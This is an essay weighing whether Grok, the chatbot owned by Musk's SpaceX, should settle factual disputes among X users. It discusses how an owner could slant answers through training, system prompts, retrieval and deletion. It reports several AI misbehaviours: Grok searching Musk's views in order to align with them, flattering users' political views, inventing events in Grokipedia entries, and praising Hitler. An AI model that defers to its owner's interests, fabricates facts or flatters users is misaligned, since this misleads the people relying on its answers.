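# Conflicts of interest when a platform owner's chatbot settles disputes among its users

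## How Grok came to answer disputes on X, and what a conflict of interest is

Grok is a chatbot that answers questions in public on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Elon Musk controls the company that runs both. Since March 2025, users have tagged Grok under one another's posts to ask whether a claim is true, and it replies in the same thread, usually within minutes. Musk also posts on X and takes sides in politics, so he is often a party to the disputes his chatbot settles.

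Some people think a platform owner's chatbot should not judge disputes among the platform's users at all. Others think it does more good than harm. A third group would leave the work to Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers write and rate short corrections to posts. X shows a correction to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

### One exchange, step by step

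In a hypothetical case, Ana writes on X that Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, has raised its monthly price twice this year. Ben, a satisfied customer, thinks she is wrong and replies, "@grok is this true?"

When Ben tags @grok, the model behind the account first reads its system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that precedes every conversation and that users normally do not see. It then reads Ben's question and the post he is asking about. Next it searches the web or X and reads the results, a step called retrieval. The results might include Starlink's price page, news articles and posts from annoyed customers. Finally, it writes a few sentences, which the @grok account posts under Ben's message, where Ana and anyone else who opens the thread can read them. Researchers call a message like Ben's a fact-checking request, and they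 sort the answers into four verdicts: true, false, mixed or declined.

Ben's wording, "@grok is this true?", was the most common message that users sent to the bot in the six months after the feature began, according to Indicator. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues found that Grok replied to about 62% of the posts that called on it in the autumn of 2025, and that half of its replies had 20 or fewer views after two days. They also sorted the roles that Grok plays in conversations. It acts as a "truth arbiter" when it decides a question that several users contest, as Ana and Ben have asked it to do.

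### The rollout, and who may ask now

Users could tag Grok in threads from 7 March 2025, the date *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) gives for Grok's integration into X. Much of the press's early information about the feature came from the chatbot. According to heise's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*, Grok told users they could continue a public conversation by replying to it, without tagging it again. When heise tried this, Grok did not reply.

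In early August 2025 the company opened the feature to all users, with tighter limits for those who did not pay, Mei and colleagues write. Since 12 March 2026, according to Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026), only Premium and Premium+ subscribers can summon Grok into a thread. *The function to ask questions to the aGrok chatbot in X* (Hüseynzadə, 2026) lists the prices as $8 and $40 a month. Free users can still question Grok in its own tab on X, according to GameRevolution's *X Restricts Access To ‘Ask Grok’ to Premium Users*, but the answers do not appear under the disputed post. If Ben subscribes and Ana does not, he can ask Grok for a public verdict on her post, but she cannot tag Grok in reply unless she pays.

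Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok, for any purpose, in the last seven days of August 2025, before the paywall. The main count of fact-checking requests comes from *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which covers English-language requests to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search company whose bot also answers tags on X. The paper's first version reported about 1.67 million requests between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The updated figure, cited in *Fact-check?* (2026), is 1,555,275. Some of these users were joking, or tagged the bot to mock the person who had posted.

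It is unclear which model now replies when users tag @grok. Mei and colleagues gave Grok 4 as the current version at the time of their study. The company has since released newer models, including Grok 4.6 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026), but @grok doesn't necessarily use the flagship model. All three large studies of Grok's public replies used data from 2025, so their findings may not apply to the current model. The account that answers Ben is also separate from Grok Bot, a newer agent that operates a computer and carries out tasks. Musk announced in October 2026 that Grok Bot would use other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude (Constantin, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, 2026).

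### Other networks

Most other networks that have added a chatbot keep its conversations with users private, Bobek and colleagues note, as Meta does with Meta AI on Instagram. But Meta has tested a feature closer to Grok on Threads, its competitor to X, according to NeuronFeed's summary of a TechCrunch report. In the test, people with public accounts could tag Meta AI and get a public reply from the @meta.ai account. Meta said the feature was meant to give context about trends and breaking stories, and the sample questions were mild ones about the World Cup and the Met Gala. It is unclear whether the feature has gone beyond a test.

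Meta's chatbot has also posted in Facebook groups. In April 2024 it reportedly told a New York parenting group that it had a disabled and academically gifted child (DW, *Fact check*, 2025). Meta owns Threads, Facebook and the chatbot, so the same conflict of interest would arise as on X if users began asking Meta AI who was right about Meta. Perplexity's bot does the same job as Grok in the same threads, but Perplexity does not own X.

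### Who owns X and Grok

Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. His AI company, xAI, built Grok. Musk controlled both companies when tagging began, but they were separate until xAI absorbed X later that month. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX announced that it was acquiring xAI (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*). Fortune (2026) compared the mergers to a Russian doll, with the social network now inside the rocket company. In early July the xAI account on X announced the company's new name, SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). By then SpaceX had sold shares to the public.

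The share sale brought in outside investors but gave them little say. Musk held 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX when it filed its prospectus, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). In the amended filing, the *S-1/A*, SpaceX told investors that Musk would be able to control the outcome of any matter needing shareholder approval, including the election of directors. The company would therefore count as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, and it intended to use the exemptions that come with that status, which include not needing a majority of independent directors. For practical purposes, then, Musk owns both the network and the chatbot through SpaceX.

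### Four places where the company can shape an answer

Ben's question about Starlink passes through several stages, and the company has a hand in each.

The first is training, long before Ben asks anything. A model learns from a vast amount of text and then from graded examples of good and bad answers, and its developer chooses both. According to Mei and colleagues, Grok's developer also gave it data from X, both in training and when it answers. If graders marked down answers that relied on newspaper reports about Musk's businesses, the model would learn to give such reports less weight. Ben might then read "mixed" where the record supports "true", even if nobody at the company had ever mentioned Starlink. Tommaso Canetta, deputy director of the Italian fact-checking project Pagella Politica, raised a similar concern when he spoke to DW about the "diet" of chatbots. Given Musk's support for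 Donald Trump, he saw a clear danger of political control over what Grok learns from. He was describing a risk, and evidence of whether it has happened is hard to get because training is the stage that outsiders see least.

The system prompt is much easier to change. An employee can add a sentence, and it will apply to every later reply. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* quotes the line "You are extremely skeptical" from one published version for tagged replies. Another line advising caution about unconfirmed reports on SpaceX would look harmless but tilt the answer to Ben. Such changes have happened. In February 2025, before tagging began, Grok briefly refused to use sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation, and an xAI cofounder blamed an employee's unapproved edit, as Fortune (2025) reported. SpaceXAI keeps a public repository of prompts for its chat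 assistant and the @grok bot, so outsiders can inspect this stage more easily than the others, to the extent that the published text matches the text in use.

Retrieval matters most for news. Training can't supply this year's Starlink prices, so Grok's answer depends on what its search returns. The company decides where the search looks, how it ranks the results and how many of them the model reads, and it owns one of the places searched. If Starlink's own posts ranked above its customers' complaints, Grok could summarise the results faithfully and still give Ben Starlink's side. This could happen without anyone intending it. In a statement that Willison reproduces, xAI said that when a user asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it would search for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic, to align itself with the company. According to xAI, the model arrived at this behaviour by reasoning from the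 fact that xAI had made it.

The last stage comes after the answer is public. If Grok sides with Ana and the reply spreads, the company can delete it, suspend the account or switch off the function. It has used such powers for purposes few people would object to. In January 2026, for example, it stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. But no technical barrier limits the company to such uses. SpaceXAI also runs X's main feed, so it has some influence over how many people see a reply it leaves up.

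Deletion is the most selective of these tools, because the company can see an answer first and then remove only that one. Training is the least selective, because a change meant for one subject tends to affect others. Every chatbot developer, including Perplexity, has to make choices about training, prompts and search, and there is no neutral setting. But Perplexity cannot decide which replies stay up on X, and it does not own the posts that people are arguing about.

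### What a conflict of interest is

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In 1993 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the job exists to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of a trial. The secondary interest is something else the professional wants, often money. The US Institute of Medicine's 2009 report *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* used nearly the same wording, but referred to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. A surgeon who buys shares in a company that makes a hip implant has a conflict of interest from that day, even if she always picks the best implant for the patient.

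Thompson did not think that secondary interests, such as a doctor's need to earn a living, were wrong in themselves. They become a problem when they carry too much weight in a decision that the primary interest should govern. He also explained that rules should not wait for proof of bad motives, because outsiders, and sometimes the decision-makers themselves, cannot reliably tell what motivated a particular judgment.

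In Grok's case, the conflict of interest belongs to the company, which offers the verdicts and controls the stages that produce them. The chatbot itself has no shares or salary, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is torn between duty and gain. The primary interest is that Ben should get an accurate answer, and the same answer he would get if a stranger owned Starlink. Whether the company owes him this is debatable, since X is a private business and Grok holds no office. But the company does invite people to rely on Grok's answers. Fortune noted that the prospectus describes Grok as "truth-seeking".

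Three other problems are easy to confuse with a conflict of interest. Suppose Starlink has raised its price twice, but Grok tells Ben the claim is false.

The Starlink answer may simply be a mistake, perhaps from an out-of-date page. Grok has made errors that no one at the company stood to gain from. According to DW, it once told users that a video of an impossibly large anaconda in the Amazon was real.

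It may be bias, a lean that shows up across many answers. A model that relied too heavily on company websites would go wrong about every internet provider, including Starlink's competitors, even without a conflict of interest. The narrower kind of bias that matters here is partiality, a measured tendency to treat one's own company or owner more favourably than others in similar cases. To find it, someone has to ask the same question about Starlink and about its competitors many times and compare the results.

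Or it may be corruption, if a manager had the answer changed to protect sales. That would be deliberate, and proving it would require documents or witnesses.

All of these cases involve a conflict of interest, and they would even if Grok had answered correctly. The ownership of the companies is enough to establish the conflict, so the conflict proves little about Grok's replies.

Conflicts of interest differ in severity. Thompson's test, which the Institute of Medicine adopted, judges severity by how likely the secondary interest is to sway the judgment and how much harm would follow if it did. The likelihood rises with the size of the interest and the discretion of the person judging. The harm depends on how many people the decision affects and whether anyone can review it. X does badly on likelihood, because its interest is very large and it has wide discretion at all four stages. The potential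 harm is less clear. A single reply that twenty people see can do little damage, but Grok posts a great many replies, and a change to the system prompt alters all the later ones.

### What the owner stands to gain or lose

The secondary interests on X are more varied than a surgeon's shares.

- Musk's own posts. Users can tag Grok under anything he writes, and a verdict of "false" then stands beneath his name on his own network. It may cost more than pride. The SpaceX prospectus names his political statements and the media attention he attracts as risks to shareholders, as Phillips (2026), in *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight*, reported.
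- His companies. Besides SpaceX and Starlink there is the carmaker Tesla, which owned about 19 million SpaceX shares at the time of the filing and is building a chip factory with it, according to Phillips. The AI and social media business was short of money when SpaceX took it over: Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) put its debts in the billions of dollars.
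- Political allies. DW described Musk in May 2025 as a fierce supporter of President Trump. The US government is also a customer, and Semafor singled it out as a very important one for SpaceX. A fact-checking request about a federal agency may therefore concern someone who pays the owner's bills.
- Rivals. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later clashed with it, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) recalls, and Grok competes with its products. News organisations belong here as well, since X competes with them for readers and Musk often disputes their reporting.
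- Regulation. The prospectus lists investigations into allegations that Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent, including images of children, according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. Users argue on X about those investigations and about the officials who run them, and they can ask Grok who is right.
- Engagement. Summoning Grok into a thread is now part of a paid subscription, one that X pushes heavily, as Landymore, in *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*, observes. Ben is a paying customer and Ana may not be. A company that wants him to renew has some reason to prefer answers that he will like, whatever the subject and whoever owns Starlink.

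These interests can conflict. Anthropic competes with SpaceXAI but also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' account of the prospectus, so it is hard to say which answer about Anthropic would suit the owner best. A chatbot that flatters its owner can also embarrass him. Landymore writes that the feature has sometimes backfired, as when Grok rated Musk a better role model than Jesus Christ and a genius on a par with Isaac Newton.

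## The case that an owner's chatbot should not judge its users' disputes

Many critics of Grok's role on X object to who controls it. Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, argued there in *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) that when someone else controls a chatbot's system prompt, training data and algorithms, users get "a filtered version of reality that serves the controller's interests". *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon* (Kirschenbaum, 2026) describes Grok as "something like a mascot, a magistrate, and an alter-ego for Musk".

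In Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*, Alex Mahadevan, who teaches media literacy at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, objected that X users were "asking a tool known for hallucinating" to check facts. He also granted that Grok gets facts right and cites credible sources. His objection, unlike Masnick's, would largely disappear if Grok stopped making errors.

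Masnick also claimed that centralised AI systems will "inevitably" serve the powerful. That is hard to defend if he meant every answer, since Grok often contradicts Musk. A more careful version of the argument makes no prediction about what Grok will answer:

1. Someone who judges a dispute should have no stake in it that a reasonable observer would expect to sway the judgment.
2. The owner of X has such a stake in some of the disputes that users bring to Grok.
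3. The owner controls how Grok produces its answers.
4. Users cannot see when the owner uses that control.
5. So the arrangement is unsound, even when the answers are right.

### Why judges step aside without proof of bias

The first premise comes from the old legal maxim that no one should be judge in their own cause. A Roman imperial decree of 376 AD forbade people to decide their own cases. In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke ruled that the College of Physicians could not judge a case to which it was a party. James Madison later explained that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity".

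Courts can disqualify a judge for having an interest in a case without proof that it affected the ruling. Lord Cottenham heard a canal company's case as Lord Chancellor while he owned shares in the company. Nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him, but in 1852 the House of Lords held that they disqualified him.

The US Supreme Court explained the reasoning at length in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009). A West Virginia jury had ordered the coal company Massey to pay $50 million. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help the lawyer Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court. Benjamin won, refused three times to step aside, and joined the 3–2 majority that threw out the award. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Benjamin should not have heard the case.

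Benjamin said he had found no bias in himself, and the Supreme Court did not dispute this. But the majority reasoned, much as Thompson had about doctors, that judges can misread their own motives and nobody else can easily check them. Courts therefore ask whether the interest would tempt an average judge. In an earlier case, the Court had disqualified a village mayor who tried people for possessing alcohol and received extra pay only if he convicted them. The Court accepted that some mayors would ignore the $12 at stake in that case.

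The company behind Grok may not know how much its training choices have biased an answer, and users can't tell by reading it.

Musk does not write Grok's replies himself, so the closer parallel is *Caperton*, in which the Court extended the maxim to cases where "a man chooses the judge in his own cause" without the other side's consent. Musk's company built Grok and can rebuild it. Ana did not consent to having Grok judge her post on Starlink prices, because only Ben chose to ask it.

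There are reasons to apply the maxim cautiously. In his dissent in *Caperton*, Chief Justice John Roberts argued that a probability of bias was too vague a standard. Justice Antonin Scalia expected lawyers to use that standard as a tactic. X users could do the same by blaming the owner for any verdict they disliked. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule has called the maxim a misleading half-truth. Legislatures often set their own members' pay, for example, because giving the job to someone else has drawbacks too. The first premise can therefore establish only that a stake counts against a judge, because whether to replace the judge depends on who else is available.

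### A judge whose rulings bind nobody

The rules for judges are strict partly because judges can take away someone's money or liberty. Grok has no such power, and Ana is free to ignore whatever it tells Ben. This objection weakens the first premise.

But people who only give advice also have to manage their conflicts of interest. Medicine has conflict-of-interest rules even though patients can refuse a doctor's recommendation. Users can also ignore search results, yet the European Union's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies, as Finke and Casper (2026) point out in *Corporate Loyalty*.

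A non-binding verdict can also hurt whoever it goes against. In October 2025 Grok wrongly told users that the news channel MSNBC had passed off an aerial video from 2017 as new. Politicians including Senator Ted Cruz then accused the channel of lying, according to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*. Cruz later deleted his post. Grok's answer may have been an ordinary mistake, but a false answer given to suit the owner would have done MSNBC the same damage.

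So a weaker form of the first premise holds. The company does not owe Ana the impartiality of a court, but if it has a stake in her dispute, she and Ben still have a reason to trust the verdict less.

### Five disputes

Most of what users ask Grok has little to do with Musk. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* gives three examples from one day: whether air-conditioning companies mark up refrigerant by 1,000% or more, whether Keir Starmer and Bill Gates were trying to eliminate livestock by 2030, and whether a basketball player had made the comments a reporter attributed to him. The second is a partial exception, since Musk has quarrelled in public with both Starmer and Gates.

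Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about the result of a football match. The company has little or no conflict of interest. It might want to please Ben because he subscribes, but it would have that motive in every dispute, and a wrong score is easy to catch. US courts ignore interests that are "too remote and insubstantial", and this would surely be one of them.

A claim that a Tesla's doors jam after a crash gives Musk a direct conflict of interest, much like Lord Cottenham's. He runs Tesla and owns a large stake in it. SpaceX, which he also runs, is a separate company, so its conflict is one step removed. The possible harm is also greater than in most disputes, because someone who wrongly believes the car is safe may keep driving it. The same reasoning applies to Musk's other businesses, which range from rockets to brain implants, as ABC News (2026) put it.

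When users ask Grok about a post by Musk, the owner is a party to the dispute, so the conflict of interest is direct. In June 2025 Musk alleged that Trump's name appeared in unreleased files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Al Jazeera analysed the top 3,000 posts that mentioned Grok in response and found that about 20% of the queries asked it to confirm or deny the allegation. Musk later deleted the post, so his interest in the answer may have changed.

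Grok does sometimes go against Musk. Landymore (2026) reports in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* that in November 2026 the chatbot criticised him for his friendly dealings with a Nazi on X. But Musk can respond in ways that no ordinary litigant can. After Grok told a user in 2025 that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence, he called the answer a "major fail" and later promised to correct the data used to train the next model.

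A bill on platform liability would affect X along with its competitors. Networks have a stake in such laws. Meta, for example, lobbied for immunity from child-harm lawsuits as part of the Kids Online Safety Act, as Mion (2026) reported in *Meta lobbies Congress for immunity from lawsuits alleging online harm to children*. For X the conflict is usually indirect, and a law that hurt Meta more than X might even help Musk.

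The owner's interest in a dispute becomes direct when the company is in court over the same question. Puri (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States Over Grok AI*, reported that Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX in November 2026, alleging that Grok had generated child sexual abuse material and sexualised images of people without their consent. The US Supreme Court has drawn a similar line for judges. It held that an Alabama justice should not have voted in an insurance case because he was suing an insurer in a nearly identical one. His colleagues might have belonged to a class action against their own insurers, but the Court found that interest too slight to disqualify them.

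An answer that suits the owner may still be correct. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. Masnick (2026), in *Judge To xAI*, agreed that the law had problems, including that it covered edits people had consented to. If xAI's chatbot, Grok, told a user that the law was too broad, it would be agreeing with both xAI and one of xAI's harshest critics.

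The last dispute is over a claim that a rival AI company, such as OpenAI, has misused customers' data. A verdict against OpenAI would not pay SpaceX directly, so the conflict is indirect, but it could be substantial. In 1973 the Supreme Court decided that a board of optometrists could not hear a case against competing optometrists.

The second premise is therefore true of some disputes and false of many others. That supports the narrow conclusion that Grok should not judge questions about Musk, his companies and perhaps their closest rivals. Critics who want Grok to stop judging altogether need to explain why it shouldn't settle disputes about football either. They could argue that users can't always tell which disputes involve the owner's interests, but that argument isn't very persuasive when the dispute is about a football score.

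### Control that users cannot see

SpaceXAI controls Grok's training, instructions and search, but it cannot reliably dictate every answer. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that Grok still draws on Wikipedia and Reuters, which Musk has disparaged. The owner also has a commercial reason not to slant Grok's answers. Alexander Howard, an advocate of open government, told Al Jazeera that a chatbot made to fit Musk's idea of the facts would not be viable for businesses, which need accurate information. These points weaken the third premise somewhat, although a company can slant a few answers without precisely controlling all of them.

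The fourth premise is strong for someone like Ben, who sees only Grok's short reply under his post. It is weaker for researchers, who can read Grok's published prompts and test how it searches. Finke and Casper write that AI models can favour their makers in ways that are "undetectable through normal interactions", and that finding the slant takes statistical tests on many answers.

Defenders of Grok can reply that every arbiter has an owner or a funder. "All models are 'aligned' to some set of ideals or preferences," the computing professor Jeremy Blackburn told PolitiFact. PolitiFact is part of the Poynter Institute, where Mahadevan works, and it disclosed this in the article that quoted him. The first premise has to be a matter of degree, because if it ruled out everyone with an owner, nobody would be left to check facts.

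A chatbot's owner can be compared to a newspaper's. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns the *Washington Post*, which covers Amazon. In 2024 he stopped the paper from endorsing a candidate for president. The paper's own journalists soon reported his decision, and some staff resigned. A newspaper owner who wants to slant the news usually has to go through editors and reporters, who may refuse or tell a competitor. Editing Grok's system prompt doesn't require that kind of cooperation. However, SpaceXAI publishes its prompts, while newspapers generally don't publish their editors' instructions.

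Newspaper readers can buy a different paper. US regulators were stricter with broadcasters, who needed a licence, and for decades the fairness doctrine required stations to present contrasting points of view. Grok falls somewhere between newspapers and broadcasters. X has let outside developers run their own bots, as Transcribed Media's *@Grok is this true?* (2025) noted, so users can ask a competitor in the same thread, but X decides whether to keep allowing those bots.

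Meta's fact-checkers also had a conflict of interest. Meta paid outside organisations to check posts on Facebook and Instagram, and announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme in the US. Fact-checkers that depended on this money had some reason not to offend Meta. But they wrote their own verdicts and published them under their own names, so Meta could stop paying them but could not quietly change their verdicts. Meta also announced its most controversial restriction on their work, an exemption for politicians' posts.

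The comparison weakens the first premise as a general rule. It weakens the third and fourth less, because newspapers and paid fact-checkers put people who can speak up between the owner and the verdict.

The argument also does not depend on disliking Musk. Truth Social, the network run by Donald Trump's media company, has an AI answer engine built on Perplexity's technology. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, calls it "a sort of Grok for Truth Social". Using an outside supplier provides some separation between the owner and the chatbot, but Trump has a stake in a very large share of the disputes on his network.

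### Unsound even when right

In *Grok, Is This True?* (2025), the philosopher Nicholas Kreuder offers one explanation of what can be wrong with relying on an owner's chatbot even when its answers are correct. He imagines a student whose rich but vengeful uncle pays for medical school. Even if the uncle never withdraws the money, the student is less free, because her career depends on his moods. Kreuder thinks people who rely on chatbots are in a similar position, since the owners could change the answers at any moment.

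The more easily Ben could do without Grok, the less this applies to him. If he can open a news site in another tab, he isn't much like the student. Kreuder worries that habitual users gradually lose the ability to check things for themselves.

A correct answer is also less useful if readers can't tell whether to believe it. Suppose Ana starts out thinking that the claim about the Tesla's doors has a 50% chance of being true, and that an independent checker gets such claims right 90% of the time. If the checker tells her the claim is false, she should be 90% confident that it is.

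Now suppose the answer comes from Grok. Ana thinks Grok is just as accurate when left alone, but that there is a 20% chance the company has set it to clear Tesla regardless of the facts. Grok would then answer "false" 92% of the time if the claim were false, and 28% of the time if it were true. After a verdict of "false", Ana should be only about 77% confident that the claim is false (0.92 divided by 1.20). Her confidence should be this low even if the company has never interfered with the answer, because she has no way of knowing that.

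If Grok's verdict is instead that the claim is true, Ana should still be 90% confident in it, because the interference she fears would never produce that verdict. The conflict of interest makes only the answers that suit the owner less credible. This also hurts Musk, because Grok can do little to clear Tesla of a false accusation.

The result depends heavily on the invented 20% figure. If Ana put the chance of interference at 1%, a verdict of "false" would leave her about 89% confident, and she would lose almost nothing by asking Grok. Judging how much the argument matters in practice would require knowing how often the company has interfered with answers, and whether Grok's verdicts favour Musk and his businesses over others in similar cases. It also matters what share of fact-checking requests involve his interests, how much readers believe the replies, and whether they have another source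 that is as quick and accurate.

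## The case that the chatbot does more good than harm

Defenders of Grok think an arbiter with a conflict of interest can still be better than none. Before March 2025, if Ben doubted Ana's post about Starlink, he could look up the price himself, ask strangers, or hope that a professional fact-checker would look into it. Fact-checkers rarely check ordinary users' posts, so most such disputes went unanswered. According to Cointelegraph's *Vitalik Buterin Says Grok Keeps Musk’s X Honest*, Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, considers Grok a "net improvement" to X because it often contradicts people who ask it to confirm an extreme belief. He ranked only Community Notes higher, despite concerns that the company tunes Grok to Musk's views.

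### Answers for people who had none

Users request far more fact-checks than human fact-checkers could write. Renault and colleagues found 447,083 posts between March and September 2025 that tagged the bot to ask for a fact-check of another post. A newsroom that published ten fact-checks a day would need more than 120 years to write that many. Users often ask about the same viral claims, so fewer fact-checks would be needed, but no newsroom could answer within minutes or in as many languages.

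Grok doesn't reply to many of the posts that tag it, though, and only subscribers can now call on it in a thread. The paywall seriously weakens this argument, because the people with the fewest other sources are probably among the least likely to pay. Defenders can answer that reading is still free, so when one user pays to ask, everyone else in the thread can see the reply.

Fast answers also spread mistakes. According to Prospect, Grok's error about the MSNBC video began when a user who already doubted footage of an anti-Trump protest in Boston uploaded screenshots of it. Without Grok, that user would have had only a suspicion. So the value of quick answers depends on how often they are right compared with what people would otherwise have believed.

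Another reason to prefer a chatbot to a human expert, according to Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026), is that it never loses patience and people can accept its corrections without losing face. But the article notes that chatbot conversations are generally private. On X, Grok would correct Ana in front of everyone reading the thread, after Ben called it in.

### Why chatbots tend to agree on the facts

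In January 2026 an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good as she drove her car in Minneapolis. Musk claimed that she had "tried to run people over". When a user asked Grok whether the video supported his claim, it said no. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews observed that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers about the shooting, and argued that this was not a coincidence.

His first reason is that developers train their models on very similar text, so the models learn much the same picture of the world. The Argument adds that Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and scientific journals are among the largest sources in a dataset used to train both Google's T5 and Meta's Llama, and that developers then train their models to follow expert consensus. Finally, a chatbot behaves much the same way for everyone who asks a question without much context, whereas a social media feed shows each user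 something different.

Matthews therefore calls chatbots a "converging" medium, meaning that they bring people's beliefs closer together. He compares them to American television in the 1960s, when 90% of the sets in use at dinnertime showed one of three network newscasts. The philosopher Dan Williams made a related argument in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026). He thinks social media moved influence from experts to the public, and that chatbots are moving some of it back.

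There is some evidence that Grok does more good than harm. Vox notes that Grok and Perplexity strongly disagreed on only a small fraction of the requests in the study by Renault and colleagues. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of Musk's plans for Grok, concedes in *Who controls the past,’ ran the Party slogan, ‘controls the future* that nobody could reproduce a Grok answer Musk once posted that echoed Musk's own opinions. When Marcus tried, Grok gave something much closer to the consensus view.

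In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tested the idea on a larger scale, with simulated users whose opinions came from survey data. He found that every chatbot moved these users away from extreme positions, Grok towards the centre-right and the others towards the centre-left. The chatbots' answers almost never supported claims that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism.

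The technologist James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), objected that the users in Burn-Murdoch's test were language models and that Burn-Murdoch had assumed how far they would move. Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's position. On a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right), a user at 90 who hears an answer at 60 ends up at 84. The 20% is hard to justify, since it comes from research on chatbots instructed to persuade people. But any positive weight would move this user towards 60, so the assumption affects only the size of the shift. The test is therefore poor evidence of what people believe after hearing a chatbot's answer, though it is decent evidence of what chatbots say.

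*AI Pandering*, a second experiment with simulated users, found contrary evidence. It tested ChatGPT and Grok in longer conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user's politics, as they inferred them. Matthews had named this kind of flattery as his biggest doubt about his own theory. Flattery may matter less on X, where the question is usually short and both sides read the same reply.

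### How far the company can bend the consensus

Convergence lasts only as long as the company allows it. In 2025, the *New York Times* asked successive versions of Grok questions from an ideology survey. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, updates had moved more than half of its answers to the right but about a third, mostly on social issues, to the left. The company could evidently shift Grok's politics, though not very precisely.

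Williams considers this imprecision a safeguard. Hvylya's *Musk tried to build an anti-woke AI Grok still sided with fact-checkers* quotes his view that it is "simply very difficult" to build a system that is reliable across many topics and also spreads conspiracy theories. His main example is the July 2025 update, which was supposed to make Grok less politically correct. After it, Grok began praising Hitler, and the company had to reverse course. Williams accepts that the difficulty may be temporary, and he calls his wider thesis "highly speculative" in Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage of a decade*. He also warns that when experts are wrong, chatbots that all agree with them would make the error harder to correct.

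The bigger weakness is that Williams describes an attempt to change a model's whole outlook, while an owner with a conflict of interest may need to change very little. Thousands of texts in the training data describe the 2020 election, but Grok's answer to Ben depends on search results, which the company could skew without making Grok any worse at law or physics.

Grokipedia, Musk's encyclopedia written by Grok, shows that mostly accurate text can still be slanted. Williams thinks it is generally fairly reliable. The journalist Charlie Savage found that the biographical facts in his own entry were correct, but that Grok had invented articles and events in order to include conservative criticism of him. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) reports that Grok removed most of the inventions after he wrote about them and a reader suggested an experiment. Both men could be right, since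 a reader who checked Savage's career history would have found no errors.

### Cases in which Grok contradicted Musk or his allies

On 16 July 2026 Trump gave a televised address on election security. During the speech, David J. Freeman, a pro-Trump commentator with more than 1.5 million followers on X, pressed Grok to change its verdict on the 2020 election. Grok replied, "Speeches don't rewrite certified history", as Raw Story's *MAGA pundit implodes debating Grok about Trump* (2026) reported. Freeman insisted that the election was stolen, then asked whether Mike Pence, Trump's vice president at the time, had helped cover it up. Grok answered no, citing more than 60 court cases and reviews by officials Trump had appointed.

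The November 2026 exchange about Musk and a Nazi account is more awkward for defenders than it first appears, because Grok gave Musk an answer he probably liked as well as one he probably didn't. It began when Musk tagged Grok under a meme that played down the Atlantic slave trade, and Grok rated the meme "mostly accurate", according to Landymore. When another user asked Grok to confirm that Musk was replying to a Nazi account, it answered "Yes" and quoted the account's statement that being called a Nazi "feels like a compliment". In a later reply, it added that Musk had replied to and reposted the account several times before.

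These cases show that Musk has not made Grok agree with him about everything, but they are much weaker evidence that the company doesn't interfere on a few subjects. If SpaceXAI had tuned Grok to defend Tesla, for instance, Grok would still have told Freeman that Trump lost. Press reports will also overstate Grok's independence, because a chatbot that contradicts its owner usually makes a better news story than one that agrees with him.

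Defenders can fairly reply that Musk's claim about Renee Good was recent and politically charged, and that an owner determined to control Grok's verdicts would surely have started with the ones beneath his own posts. They also don't need to show that Musk has no control, only that he uses it so rarely or clumsily that users are still better off with Grok than without it.

### Whether public replies expose a slant

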